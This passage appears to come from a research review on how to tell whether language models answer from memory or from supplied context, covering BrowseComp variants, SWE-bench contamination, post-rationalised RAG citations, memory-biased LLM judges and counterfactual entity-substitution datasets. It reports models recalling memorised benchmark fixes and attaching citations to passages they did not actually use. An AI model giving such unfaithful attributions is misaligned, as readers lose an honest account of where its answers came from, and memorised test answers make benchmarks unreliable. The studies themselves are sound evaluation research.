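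The newer models may know more about the world, or they may have seen the answers in training. *LiveBrowseComp* emphasises the first explanation, pointing out that a model can use broad knowledge to answer questions that never leaked. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic report that BrowseComp answers have leaked into public data. Testing the models without tools can't distinguish between these explanations.

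The researchers ran the same test on three other benchmarks. Kimi K2.6 solved 62.0% of the questions in a Chinese version of BrowseComp without tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, tools added only 5.8 to 9.0 points for three of the models. That exam tests expert knowledge and reasoning, so answering without a search engine isn't the shortcut it is on BrowseComp.

### Four attempts at each question

These percentages are *pass@4* scores, which count a question as solved if any of four attempts is right. If a model has the same chance p of answering each question on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then on average

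pass@4 = 1 − (1 − p)⁴

A model with a 13.7% chance of answering correctly on each attempt would score 44.5% on pass@4, the same as MiniMax. This is only an illustration, because real questions vary in difficulty. MiniMax's score is compatible with an average accuracy anywhere from about 11%, if it got each solved question right only once in four attempts, to 44.5%, if it got each solved question right all four times.

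Subtracting a tool-free pass@4 score from an average score with tools therefore understates the gain from context. With tools, MiniMax's average accuracy on BrowseComp was 60.4%, and its pass@4 was 73.0%. Subtracting its tool-free pass@4 of 44.5% from the average gives a gain of 15.9 points, compared with 28.5 points when both scores are pass@4.

Pass@4 is useful here because an agent that can think of the right answer once in four tries may be able to confirm it by searching, even if it wouldn't have settled on that answer unaided. But only the average across tries shows how often a model answers correctly in a single attempt.

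### Searching when the supporting pages are gone

To test whether search helps when it can't supply the answer, the researchers needed a collection of pages they could control. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) had provided one for 830 of the BrowseComp questions. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking which pages supported the clues and which contained the answer. Each question has about six supporting pages on average. When GPT-4.1 received all the supporting pages for each question, it answered 93.49% of the questions correctly, which is good evidence that the pages support the answers.

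The collection also includes about 76 misleading pages per question. To find them, Chen, Ma and colleagues had GPT-4o split each question into simpler ones and then searched Google for the simpler questions. These pages tend to be on the right subject but lack the answer.

*LiveBrowseComp* deleted every supporting page from this collection. Agents could still search it, but could find only irrelevant or misleading pages. All six models did worse than they had without tools.

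| Questions solved in four attempts (%) | No tools | Search without supporting pages |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 |

The researchers conclude that agents mainly use search to confirm guesses from memory, a pattern they call intrinsic knowledge dependence. On this view, an agent that starts with a correct guess but finds no page confirming it gradually moves towards a wrong answer. They argue that a robust agent would keep a plausible answer when its searches find no support.

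However, an agent that relied entirely on evidence would also score badly in this test, because the evidence has been removed. An agent that relied on memory and ignored its search results would have scored about the same as it did without tools. The fall in scores shows that searching changed the models' answers, so it could equally mean that they give search results a lot of weight.

Whether the fall is a fault depends on what the agent is for. Someone who only wants the right answer would prefer the agent to keep its guess, but someone who wants an answer backed by evidence might prefer it to withhold a guess that none of the pages it found supports.

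The instructions may also explain part of the fall. The prompt for models without tools told them to "make your best educated guess" when uncertain and to commit to an answer. The default search prompt told them to cross-check sources, "avoid unsupported speculation", and answer once they had enough information. An agent that followed the search prompt might withhold a correct answer it couldn't confirm, and the scores don't distinguish refusals from wrong answers. The two Kimi models used a different search prompt, so this explanation may not apply to them.

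Misleading pages could lower an agent's score even if it had no guess to confirm. In the experiments with retrieved passages, Gemma gave far more wrong answers with insufficient passages than with none. An agent may run dozens of searches and read many such pages, any of which could lead it to a wrong answer.

Pass@4 counts a question as correct if any of four attempts is right. This may widen the gap further, because a model that guesses freely can name four different candidates, while an agent looking for evidence may reach the same wrong page every time.

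Researchers could separate these explanations by giving agents a search tool that returns nothing. This would remove the misleading pages but keep the instructions. They could also ask for a best guess at the end of each failed search, to see whether the agent could still give the right answer.

### Where the search queries came from

The researchers also traced the key information in each search query to where it first appeared. They attributed the query to the model if that was the model's own reasoning, and to retrieval if it was a search result. More than half of every model's queries came from its own reasoning, and the share rose above 60% in later rounds.

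This fits with agents starting from their own guesses, but a good searcher also has to come up with things to search for. A person trying to identify the school in the BrowseComp question might list several candidates and check each one, without knowing which is right. The share could also rise in later rounds because the agent has run out of leads. A query naming the correct answer before any page had mentioned it would be stronger evidence of memory than a query naming something else that no page had mentioned.

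In the same records, the four models examined used the supporting pages they found between 24.7% and 32.2% of the time. The researchers counted a page as used if its evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. This measures use more directly than removing the tools does, but it can miss evidence that the agent used later or never mentioned. An agent may also not need to mention a page that supports a clue it has already checked.

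### Questions about events after training

*LiveBrowseComp* also provides 335 new questions whose answers models are unlikely to know. Each depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the researchers built the test. The facts come from databases of news, films, video games, sports results, earthquakes and software security flaws. The researchers left out widely reported events because developers can add these to a model soon after they happen. They also left out facts that might soon change, such as box-office totals.

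People then wrote questions that link a recent fact to other clues. One starts with a security flaw disclosed in 2026 and asks for the year of a similar flaw that scored 0.7 points higher in severity and affected an email marketing tool. The answer is 2020, but the solver needs the 2026 disclosure to identify the second flaw.

Reviewers searched for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and dropped the question if they found any. They also dropped any question that one of three people could solve within 30 minutes.

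Without tools, every model scored below 2%, answering at most six questions correctly. A few questions may still contain cues. One asks for a software product whose name relates to labour and whose Canadian maker's name includes a term for a nest-building bird. The answer is WorkTime, and a model that already knew the product might recognise it without knowing about the recent flaw.

With search, GPT 5.4 had the highest average accuracy on the new questions, 43.2%, compared with 72.1% on BrowseComp. All 11 models scored 13.8 to 35.8 points lower on the new questions than on BrowseComp. People solved 30% of BrowseComp and 31% of the new questions, so the researchers attribute the models' lower scores to being less able to rely on memory.

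Memory probably explains part of the fall in scores between BrowseComp and the new questions. On BrowseComp, agents solved a cluster of questions within a few steps, as they might if they only had to confirm an answer they already suspected, and this cluster largely disappears on the new questions. But if memory explained most of the fall, scores should have fallen further for models that knew more BrowseComp answers. MiniMax M2.5 solved nearly twice as many BrowseComp questions as GLM 5.1 without tools, yet its score with search fell by 32.4 points, compared with 34.1 for GLM 5.1. Recent, obscure pages may also be harder for agents to find than for people, and all the agents used the same search service.

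The change in rankings is weaker evidence than the change in scores. BrowseComp had a rank correlation of 0.87 with its Chinese version and 0.74 with the new questions, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With only 11 models, a few models changing places could account for the difference.

Wang and colleagues used three agents built on DeepSeek-V3.2 to write such questions automatically. The agents searched the web, filtered the facts they found and combined them into 400 English and 400 Chinese questions. Some clues could be older, but the answer had to depend on information from January 1, 2026 or later. People checked 400 of the questions against the collected evidence, and 87.8% passed every check.

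| Average accuracy (%) | English, no tools | English, with tools | Chinese, no tools | Chinese, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.0 | 46.2 | 14.0 | 38.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.0 | 44.8 | 8.8 | 36.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6.3 | 23.0 | 10.3 | 30.5 |
| GLM-5 | 1.1 | 39.2 | 2.5 | 30.5 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0 | 31.0 | 1.6 | 19.8 |

Most of the 12 models scored below 5% without tools. Claude Opus 4.8 may have done better because it learned some of the facts in training. This becomes more likely with each newer model, because the starting date for the facts stays fixed.

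DeepSeek-V3.2's scores are harder to explain. It scored below 2% on the questions people wrote for *LiveBrowseComp*, but 6.3% and 10.3% on these, well above the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It may have done better on these because it wrote them. The experiment with invented concepts found that models do somewhat better on questions they wrote themselves.

Scores with tools depend on how many tool calls an agent may make. Wang and colleagues allowed 40 per question. At its maximum reasoning setting, DeepSeek-V4-Flash exceeded that limit on 75.5% of the English questions and scored 16.5%. At a lower setting, it exceeded the limit half as often and scored 34.5%. A small context gain can therefore mean that an agent ran out of tool calls, not that it already knew the answers.

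To keep up with newer models, Wang and colleagues plan to test their questions every year with the best available models, remove questions that most of these models can answer without tools, and generate new ones.

### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

SWE-bench tests whether a model can resolve 2,294 real issues (reports of faults or requests for changes) from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code so that a set of hidden tests passes. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 issues that software engineers checked for OpenAI in 2024.

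In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models only the name of the project and the text of the issue, and asked which file needed changing. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the path of a file in the original fix. OpenAI's o3 had the highest accuracy on SWE-bench Verified, 76%.

Some issues give the file away, so the researchers also scored the models on issues that contained no file paths or import statements (lines of code that load other files). The results for o3 were:

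| Source of the issues | All issues (%) | No path or import in the text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76 | 70 |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 69 | 63 |
| Mostly newer issues, same projects | 59 | 50 |
| Seven other popular projects | 55 | 47 |

Liang and colleagues see two kinds of memorisation in this pattern. Models seem to remember the SWE-bench issues, since they do worse on other issues from the same 12 projects. They also seem to know those projects especially well, since they do worse on issues from other popular projects.

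Cues in the text could explain some of the successes. *Agentless* (2024) reports that, in a manual reading of another selection, SWE-bench Lite, about half of the issues gave the location of the file. Liang and colleagues' automatic filter found paths or imports in only 27% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. The two selections differ, but the filter may also have missed less obvious cues, such as the name of a class that a programmer would know where to find.

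The engineers who chose SWE-bench Verified rejected issues with unclear descriptions, so the file may be easier to guess from the issues they kept. This selection can't explain why o3 did worse on newer issues than on the unselected rest of SWE-bench. But newer issues may concern code written after the model's training, so o3 could have done worse on them even if it had memorised no old issues.

A model can name the correct file path without knowing the fix. Liang and colleagues tested whether models knew the fix by giving them the code immediately preceding each changed section, without the issue, and asking them to continue it. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed section exactly in 31.6% of the issues, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. Some changes may be short enough to guess, and the researchers didn't run this test on newer issues for comparison.

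### Fixes that models had seen before

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two connected reasons, faulty tests and contamination.

Engineers examined 138 issues that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and found serious problems in 59.4% of them. One issue is a request for a tool to read type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of data a variable holds. The hidden tests load a function called `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the issue, so a model could fix the fault and still fail because it used a different name.

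A model that passes tests for details missing from the issue may be remembering the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 issues that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the information given. In one, the tests required a new setting, `edit_only`, that the issue didn't specify. The model's written reasoning included a note that Django, a tool for building websites, may have introduced this setting around version 4.1 or 4.2. OpenAI treats this as contamination, but a programmer who had used the later version of Django could also have known about the setting.

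OpenAI found clearer evidence of memorisation by having GPT-5 question three other models about each issue for up to 15 turns. Given only an issue's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the issue's text and the exact code change. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a programmer's comment from another fix. These examples show that models had memorised some fixes, but not how many. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where the same method found fewer and milder cases.

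In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated how common such recall is. They gave each model an issue's identifier and a small part of its description, then revealed more of the description over several rounds. The models never saw the code. Experts judged whether the replies contained details of the task that the prompt hadn't yet revealed. They found clear signs of recall in more than 65% of the issues for every model. In more than 18%, the model recalled part of the fix or the tests.

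The 65% includes issues where a model only named an affected file or function, which it could have worked out from the description and general knowledge of the project. The 18% is better evidence of memorisation, because details of a specific fix or test are harder to infer.

### Renaming and rewriting the code

Coding agents normally do open the code, so the more useful question is how much their memory helps when they have it. Chen and colleagues tested this by disguising the code without changing what it does. They made four kinds of change:

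- They reworded the issue.
- They renamed the project's files, functions and other parts, so that `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`.
- They reordered the definitions within files.
- They rewrote the code near the fault in a different style, leaving the fault in place.

They ran the project's tests on the reordered and rewritten code to check that what had worked before still worked and that the fault remained. For the renamed version, a program translated between the new names and the original ones as the agent worked.

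| Issues solved (%) | Original | Reworded | Renamed | Reordered | Rewritten | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 43.0 | 43.4 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 46.8 | 40.4 | 43.4 | 44.6 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 66.8 |

With all four changes, the share of issues these models solved fell by 6.0 to 11.2 percentage points. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's share fell by 14.4 points, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 issues with the strongest signs of recall, so its result probably overstates the effect on the whole benchmark. All four models kept about three quarters or more of their original scores.

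Renaming had the largest effect, while rewording the issue made little difference. The agents also had to do more work. GPT-5.4-mini took 76% more actions and used most of the extra ones to find and read code. On one Django issue, an agent produced the same fix for both versions but needed 37 actions with the original code and 217 with the disguised code, a difference that pass rates alone would not show.

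The lower scores don't by themselves show that the models relied on memory, because renaming could make the task harder even for someone who had never seen the project. A programmer can infer from `QuerySet` that the code handles a set of database queries, whereas `LedgerSuite` suggests accounting.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the new names made code harder to understand, using 110 issues created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model could not have memorised these fixes, so its score should still have fallen if the names had this effect. It solved 17.27% of the issues with both the original and the disguised code. It took only 8% more actions with the disguised code, compared with 76% more on SWE-bench Verified. This suggests that the disguise mainly removed the benefit of familiarity.

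The unchanged pass rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model solved only 19 of the 110 issues (17.27%). If the disguise had reduced the score by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved 14 or 15, and chance could hide a difference that small. The newer issues were also much harder, so the ones it solved may have been simple ones where names mattered little. The researchers tested only one model this way.

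Even if the whole drop comes from lost familiarity, the models may not have memorised the fixes. A model that knows Django's code well would lose that advantage when the names change, whether or not it has seen the issue before. Researchers could test this by disguising the code for new issues from the same 12 projects, with fixes too recent for the model to have seen. If scores fell on those issues too, knowledge of the projects would be enough to explain the drop.

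## Citations attached to answers the model already had

Systems that answer from retrieved passages often add citations so that readers can check each sentence against its source. But a model may write an answer from memory and then find a passage to cite. A reader who follows the citation will find the fact there and may wrongly conclude that the answer came from that passage.

### Correct and faithful citations

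Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation *correct* if the cited passage supports the sentence, and *faithful* if the passage also causally influenced the sentence. When a model answers from memory and then cites a passage that seems to fit, they call this *post-rationalisation*. It resembles writing out reasoning for an answer already chosen.

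Suppose a model says that Berlin is the capital of Germany. One retrieved passage says the same, and another says only that Berlin has the best nightlife. Citing the first passage is correct, but the citation is faithful only if the model took its answer from that passage. If the model recalled the answer and then found the passage, the citation is unfaithful. The model might also recall the answer and cite the nightlife passage because it contains the word "Berlin", which would make the citation both incorrect and unfaithful.

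Someone who only wants to confirm that Berlin is the capital of Germany loses nothing if the citation is correct but unfaithful. Faithfulness matters more in law or medicine, where the documents can be hard to check and a reader may rely on the citation as a record of how the system reached its answer. It also matters when documents change, because a model that answers from memory may keep giving the old answer after someone has corrected the source.

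### Moving a citation with copied words

Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model would cite a passage just because it contained words from the answer. They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere trained to give answers with citations, and questions from Natural Questions. The test had three steps:

1. The model answered a question from five retrieved passages and cited them.
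2. The researchers copied a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a passage that the model had not cited for that phrase.
3. The model answered again with the altered passage, and the researchers checked whether it now cited that passage.

The copied phrase states no fact on its own, so a model that chooses citations by content should ignore it. Command R+ cited the altered passage 57% of the time when it had previously judged the passage relevant but not cited it, 55% when it had cited the passage for something else, and 12% when the passage was random.

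Wallat and colleagues summarise this as post-rationalisation in up to 57% of citations. But the figure is the share of tests in which the model cited the planted words, not the share of its ordinary citations that are unfaithful. It also excludes the 30–37% of tests in which the second answer no longer contained the copied phrase. Counting those as tests in which the model didn't cite the planted words would lower the 57% to about 36–40%.

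### Adding a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a missing control. A model might have cited the altered passage even without the copied words, so they ran the same prompt without those words and subtracted the result:

attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | words not planted)

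Each P is the share of tests in which the model cites the passage. In the main version, a citation counts only if the model attaches it to the sentence that best matches the original sentence.

In one test, researchers asked a model who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of an unrelated Batman episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, even though the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

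For passages that the model had retrieved but not cited, the control rate must be zero, because removing the copied words restores the original prompt and the model was set to give the same output for the same prompt. The raw rate therefore equals the attributable rate, which was 14.0% on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI (questions with several answers), 14.8% on HAGRID (information-seeking questions) and 2.9% on RAGTruth, which uses web text instead of Wikipedia.

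The control matters much more when researchers plant the words in a passage the model has already cited for another sentence. Suppose an answer cites passage 1 in its first sentence and passage 3 in its second. The researchers copy words from the first sentence into passage 3 and check whether the new answer cites passage 3 anywhere. The control rate is 100% because the original answer already cited passage 3.

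| Passage already cited for another sentence (%) | Words planted | Control | Attributable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 84.1 | 100 | −15.9 |
| QAMPARI | 78.9 | 100 | −21.1 |
| HAGRID | 82.0 | 100 | −18.0 |
| RAGTruth | 89.6 | 100 | −10.4 |

The rates of 79–90% are high because the researchers chose passages that the model had already cited. Without the control, they would look like evidence of widespread post-rationalisation. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, the attributable rates were 10.6% to 19.7%, though only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

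The missing control probably doesn't explain why the main rate fell from 57% to 14% on Natural Questions, since the control rate for uncited passages should be close to zero in both studies. Part of the difference arises because Wallat and colleagues left out answers that no longer contained the phrase. Command R+ could also attach several citations to one phrase, so it could cite the altered passage and keep the original citation. Khan and Bhuyan allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so Qwen had to drop the original to cite the altered passage. The studies also used different models, passages and lengths of copied phrases.

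### Rewarding correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model. All three agents were rewarded for correct final answers, and R-Search was also rewarded for steps in its search. None of the rewards depended on whether the agent cited the passage it had used.

None of the agents showed a clear improvement over the original model. Search-R1's attributable rate differed from the original's by −1.2 to +4.3 points across the four datasets, and ReSearch's by −1.6 to +0.8, but chance could explain all of these differences. R-Search had higher rates than the original on all four datasets, but only the increase on RAGTruth, from 2.9% to 5.9%, was statistically significant.

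Khan and Bhuyan conclude that training for correct answers teaches a model nothing about citing honestly. That goes further than their evidence. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, so it could have missed an agent cutting the 14.0% rate on Natural Questions by a third. The agents also had to answer from five fixed passages instead of searching for themselves. On QAMPARI, Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the questions and the original model declined 37%, so their rates cover different sets of questions.

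### What a moved citation shows

When a citation moves with copied words, it shows that the model chose the citation at least partly by matching words, but not where the answer came from. In the Heath Ledger example, the model could have read the name in the article both times and then matched words to choose a citation. It could equally have remembered the name both times. Either way, the answer would stay the same and the citation could move.

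A citation that stays in place may not be faithful either. A model could recall that Berlin is the capital, then find the passage that says so and ignore any words planted elsewhere. The planted-words test would miss this post-rationalisation because the citation is correct. The test is better at catching citations to passages that mention the answer without supporting it, like the passage about Berlin's nightlife.

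Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another possible explanation, that the model was following instructions. They had prompted it to use only the numbered passages and to end every sentence with a citation. The edited passage contained some of the answer's words, so the model may have treated it as a suitable source. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found some evidence inside a model that it can choose citations separately from answers. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short questions with either a supporting document or an irrelevant one, and copied internal activity from one run to the other to see what changed its decision to cite. Much depended on whether a name in the question, such as Uganda, also appeared in the document. The model's internal state at the answer itself was not among the strongest influences.

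Van Dort and Heuss then made the components that promoted citation 20% stronger. This restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the accuracy of the answers. Planted words could easily mislead a model that matches names, though the researchers did not test this.

### Asking the same questions without the passages

Neither planted-words study asked its questions without the passages, so neither can show whether the model could have given the cited answers from memory. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) used questions from KILT, the collection from which Khan and Bhuyan took their Natural Questions set, and found that a model without retrieval could give most of the correct answers that a retrieval system gave. But that result concerns a different system, and it can't show which citations were unfaithful.

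Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, combined a test of use with a run without passages. They found a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked again. If the model gave the false number, they counted the answer as coming from the passages. If it repeated the original number, they counted the answer as coming from memory. They also checked whether the model gave the original number when it had no passages. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were:

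| Original number without passages | Followed the altered passages | Repeated the original number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gave it | 191 | 29 | 220 |
| Model did not give it | 199 | 6 | 205 |

The model was more likely to answer from memory when it could give the original number without the passages. It repeated that number in 13.2% of these cases, compared with 2.9% of the cases where it couldn't. But it still followed the altered passages in 191 of the 220 cases where it could, so assuming that it had ignored them in all 220 would have been wrong 87% of the time.

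In the other six cases, the model repeated a number it hadn't given without the passages. The passages may have helped it remember, as familiar text seemed to do for the Wikipedia questions. Some of these cases could also be labelling errors. For one of the 35 answers counted as memory, the matching program had found "1982" inside "1982–83".

The model gave citations for all 35 of those answers. In one, it said that the Seljuk Empire began in 1037 and cited two passages, although both now gave the year as 1866. The model also cited a source for 96% of the answers that followed the passages, so a citation did not show whether an answer came from the passages.

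Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of answers came from memory by this test. The rates depend on how the researchers edit the passages. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 4.6% when they shifted dates by two to five years, but 16.3% when they shifted them by 120 to 200 years. Some answers counted as memory may therefore be reasonable rejections of an implausible date. An earlier version of the test also left the original numbers in passage titles, and correcting this reduced the Qwen model's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%.

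The test also shows only which source the model follows when its memory and the passages disagree, not which one it used when it was given the original passages.

Abbas and colleagues also used an automatic checker to score whether the passages supported the answers. Its scores barely distinguished answers from memory from the others (0.526, where 0.5 is chance). They attribute this to the model picking a passage that agrees with the answer it remembers. That could happen with ordinary passages, but the researchers had removed the original number from these, so a good checker should have detected the lack of support. Searching the cited passages for the number in the answer would have worked much better, since it was missing for all 35 answers from memory but present for 96.5% of cited answers that followed the passages. The poor score therefore reflects a weak checker as well as the difficulty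 of inferring that a model used a passage from the fact that the passage supports its answer.

### Judges that know the answer

Many evaluations use a language model to judge whether a passage supports a claim. Like a model that rates whether a context is sufficient, the judge may fill gaps in the passage from its own memory and so accept incorrect citations.

Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, give an example of a claim that could mislead such a judge. GPT-3.5 said that the band One Direction was from London and Mullingar. Adlakha and colleagues count Mullingar as correct but unsupported, because the passage did not mention it. They use "faithfulness" to mean support, and found that GPT-4's judgments of support correlated with people's at only about 0.55. GPT-4 often disagreed with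 people, but this does not show that its own knowledge was the reason.

*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) provides more direct evidence from natural language inference. It replaced premises with random ones that did not support the hypotheses. Models were still more likely to label a premise as supporting a hypothesis if they also classified the hypothesis as true. The models were older, and the test used pairs of sentences instead of citations.

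Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether 13 judge models would grade answers against a reference that contradicted their own knowledge. The judges had to follow the reference even when the researchers had replaced the correct one with a wrong one. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. When the replacement matched what a judge already believed, accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the judges understood the task.

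This experiment is only indirect evidence about citations, because it doesn't show how often a judge would approve an unsupported one. The judges had particular trouble accepting answers that matched a reference when the reference conflicted with their memory. A citation judge might instead accept a true claim that the cited passage doesn't support. Both errors could come from relying on memory over the supplied text.

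Some recent judge prompts forbid outside knowledge. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra this instruction, and *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tells its judge to treat the quoted text as the only source of support. Such instructions may help, but Lee and colleagues found that detailed instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem in their tests.

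Judges can also trust supplied information over what they know or can work out, even when that information is wrong. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether judges could tell if a cited technical standard was still in force. Given descriptions of the old and new standards, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 23 of 24 outdated citations. With an added record that wrongly listed the old standards as in force, it identified only one, and GPT-5.5's count fell from 23 to nine.

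Two automatic checkers can give very different results on the same citations. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) audited 2,000 claims from the search service Reddit Answers. A language-model judge rated 11.0% of them unsupported, while MiniCheck, a smaller model trained to compare claims with documents, rated 28.8% unsupported. The judge may have filled gaps in the cited evidence from memory, or MiniCheck may have rejected claims that had enough support. To test for the influence of memory, researchers could pair true claims with passages that don't support them and check whether a judge accepts claims it can confirm unaided more often than claims it can't.

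## Contexts that contradict what the model knows

Abbas and colleagues changed a number in the cited passages to see whether a model would answer from the passages or from memory. A passage edited to state a different answer is a *counterfactual context*. Such passages are the standard way to test whether a model uses its context, provided that the edited text supports the new answer.

### Swapping a name

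The usual way to make a passage that contradicts what a model knows is *entity substitution*. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) developed an automatic procedure for it. One of the paper's questions is whom the United States fought in the First World War, and the passage says that it declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917. Software recognises "Germany" as a place, picks another place from the dataset's answers, such as Taiwan, and replaces every mention, so that the passage says the United States declared war on Taiwan. In the published example, the model still answers "Germany".

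Longpre and colleagues kept only questions that a model had answered correctly with the original passage, and calculated

memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

The ratio ignores the many answers that match neither version. Given a passage in which "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird" rather than "Chile" or "The Crazy Chicken".

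The models were versions of T5 that the researchers had trained on Natural Questions. The ratio was 29.5% on the training questions but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not appeared in training, so the models seem mostly to have repeated answers from that training. On the training questions, the ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest model to at least 50% for the largest.

*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that a model may have a low ratio because it never knew the original answer, not because it prefers the passage. It could have read "Germany" in the original passage and "Taiwan" in the edited one without either conflicting with what it knew. First asking the question without a passage would identify most such cases.

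The ratio also depends on training. When Longpre and colleagues added edited passages to the training data, the ratio fell from 29.5% to 2.6%, and accuracy on unedited news questions rose from 21.4% to 25.8%. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports ratios below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA for a model trained to read many passages at once.

### FaithEval and ClashEval

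Two tests from 2024 gave that year's leading models longer or more varied false passages. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) contains about 4,900 problems. Some have passages that lack the answer or contradict each other, and about 1,000 have counterfactual passages. For the counterfactual ones, a model took a school science question from ARC and wrote several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong option, for example that water freezes at 100 degrees Celsius. The prompt told the tested models to use only the information in the context.

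GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the original questions correctly without a passage, but gave the false passage's answer only 47.5% of the time. People scored 95% on a sample, so the passages usually made the intended answer clear. Some of GPT-4o's other answers may have come from cues in the answer options rather than from memory. ARC is one of the tests that models can partly answer from the options alone, and any cue pointing to the true answer would remain after the passage changed.

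In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou used 1,294 questions about drug dosages, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places. They varied how false each passage was, for example by multiplying dosages by factors from 0.1 to 10, or by changing a name like Bob Green to Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface. They also included questions where the model's own answer was wrong and the passage was right, so a model couldn't do well by ignoring every passage.

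The first three columns below cover questions where the model's own answer was right and the passage was false. The last column covers questions where the model's own answer was wrong and the passage was right.

| Share of answers (%) | Kept its own correct answer | Adopted the false answer | Gave neither | Adopted the correct passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5 | 31.3 | 10.2 | 90.1 |
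| Claude Sonnet | 43.6 | 40.1 | 16.3 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8 | 49.0 | 12.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 60.8 | 6.5 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7 | 62.6 | 13.7 | 84.1 |
| Llama 3 | 20.8 | 52.9 | 26.3 | 79.3 |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted correct passages about equally often, but GPT-4o accepted nearly twice as many false ones. Models adopted a passage's answer less often when it was further from the truth or when they were more confident in their own answer. For every 10-point rise in the probability a model assigned to its own answer, the chance that it followed the passage fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

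These two effects may explain why GPT-4o followed fewer false passages in *FaithEval* than in *ClashEval*, even though *FaithEval* told it to use only the passage. Models are probably much more confident about the freezing point of water than about the maximum dose of a particular drug.

### Making 99,094 edited passages

Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, applied entity substitution on a much larger scale, mainly to produce training data that teaches models to follow their context. They started with 174,640 questions from SQuAD and TriviaQA and processed them automatically:

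1. They collected 76,953 names, dates and numbers from the SQuAD passages and sorted them into eight types.
2. For each question, software looked for a name, date or number in the passage that matched the answer.
3. It picked a random replacement of the same type and roughly similar length, and substituted it throughout the passage.
4. It discarded passages that failed basic checks, such as those that already contained the replacement.

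This produced 99,094 items, or 56.7% of the original questions. Most of the rejected questions had answers that the software didn't recognise as a name, date or number, so the dataset contains few questions with descriptive answers.

A check of 200 items found no faults, but it only covered things like whether the new name was present and the old one absent, not whether the passages made sense. In one passage, the actor David Soul was born in "Amritsar, Illinois", and the local baseball team became the Amritsar White Sox. In another example, the new answer is "Sri Lanka", but the published excerpt of the edited passage still says that the rufiyaa is the currency of the Maldives, so a model that answered "Maldives" would be following the passage.

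The procedure also doesn't check whether a particular model knew the original answer. Anyone using the dataset as a test would have to ask the model the questions without the passages to find out which items create a conflict for it.

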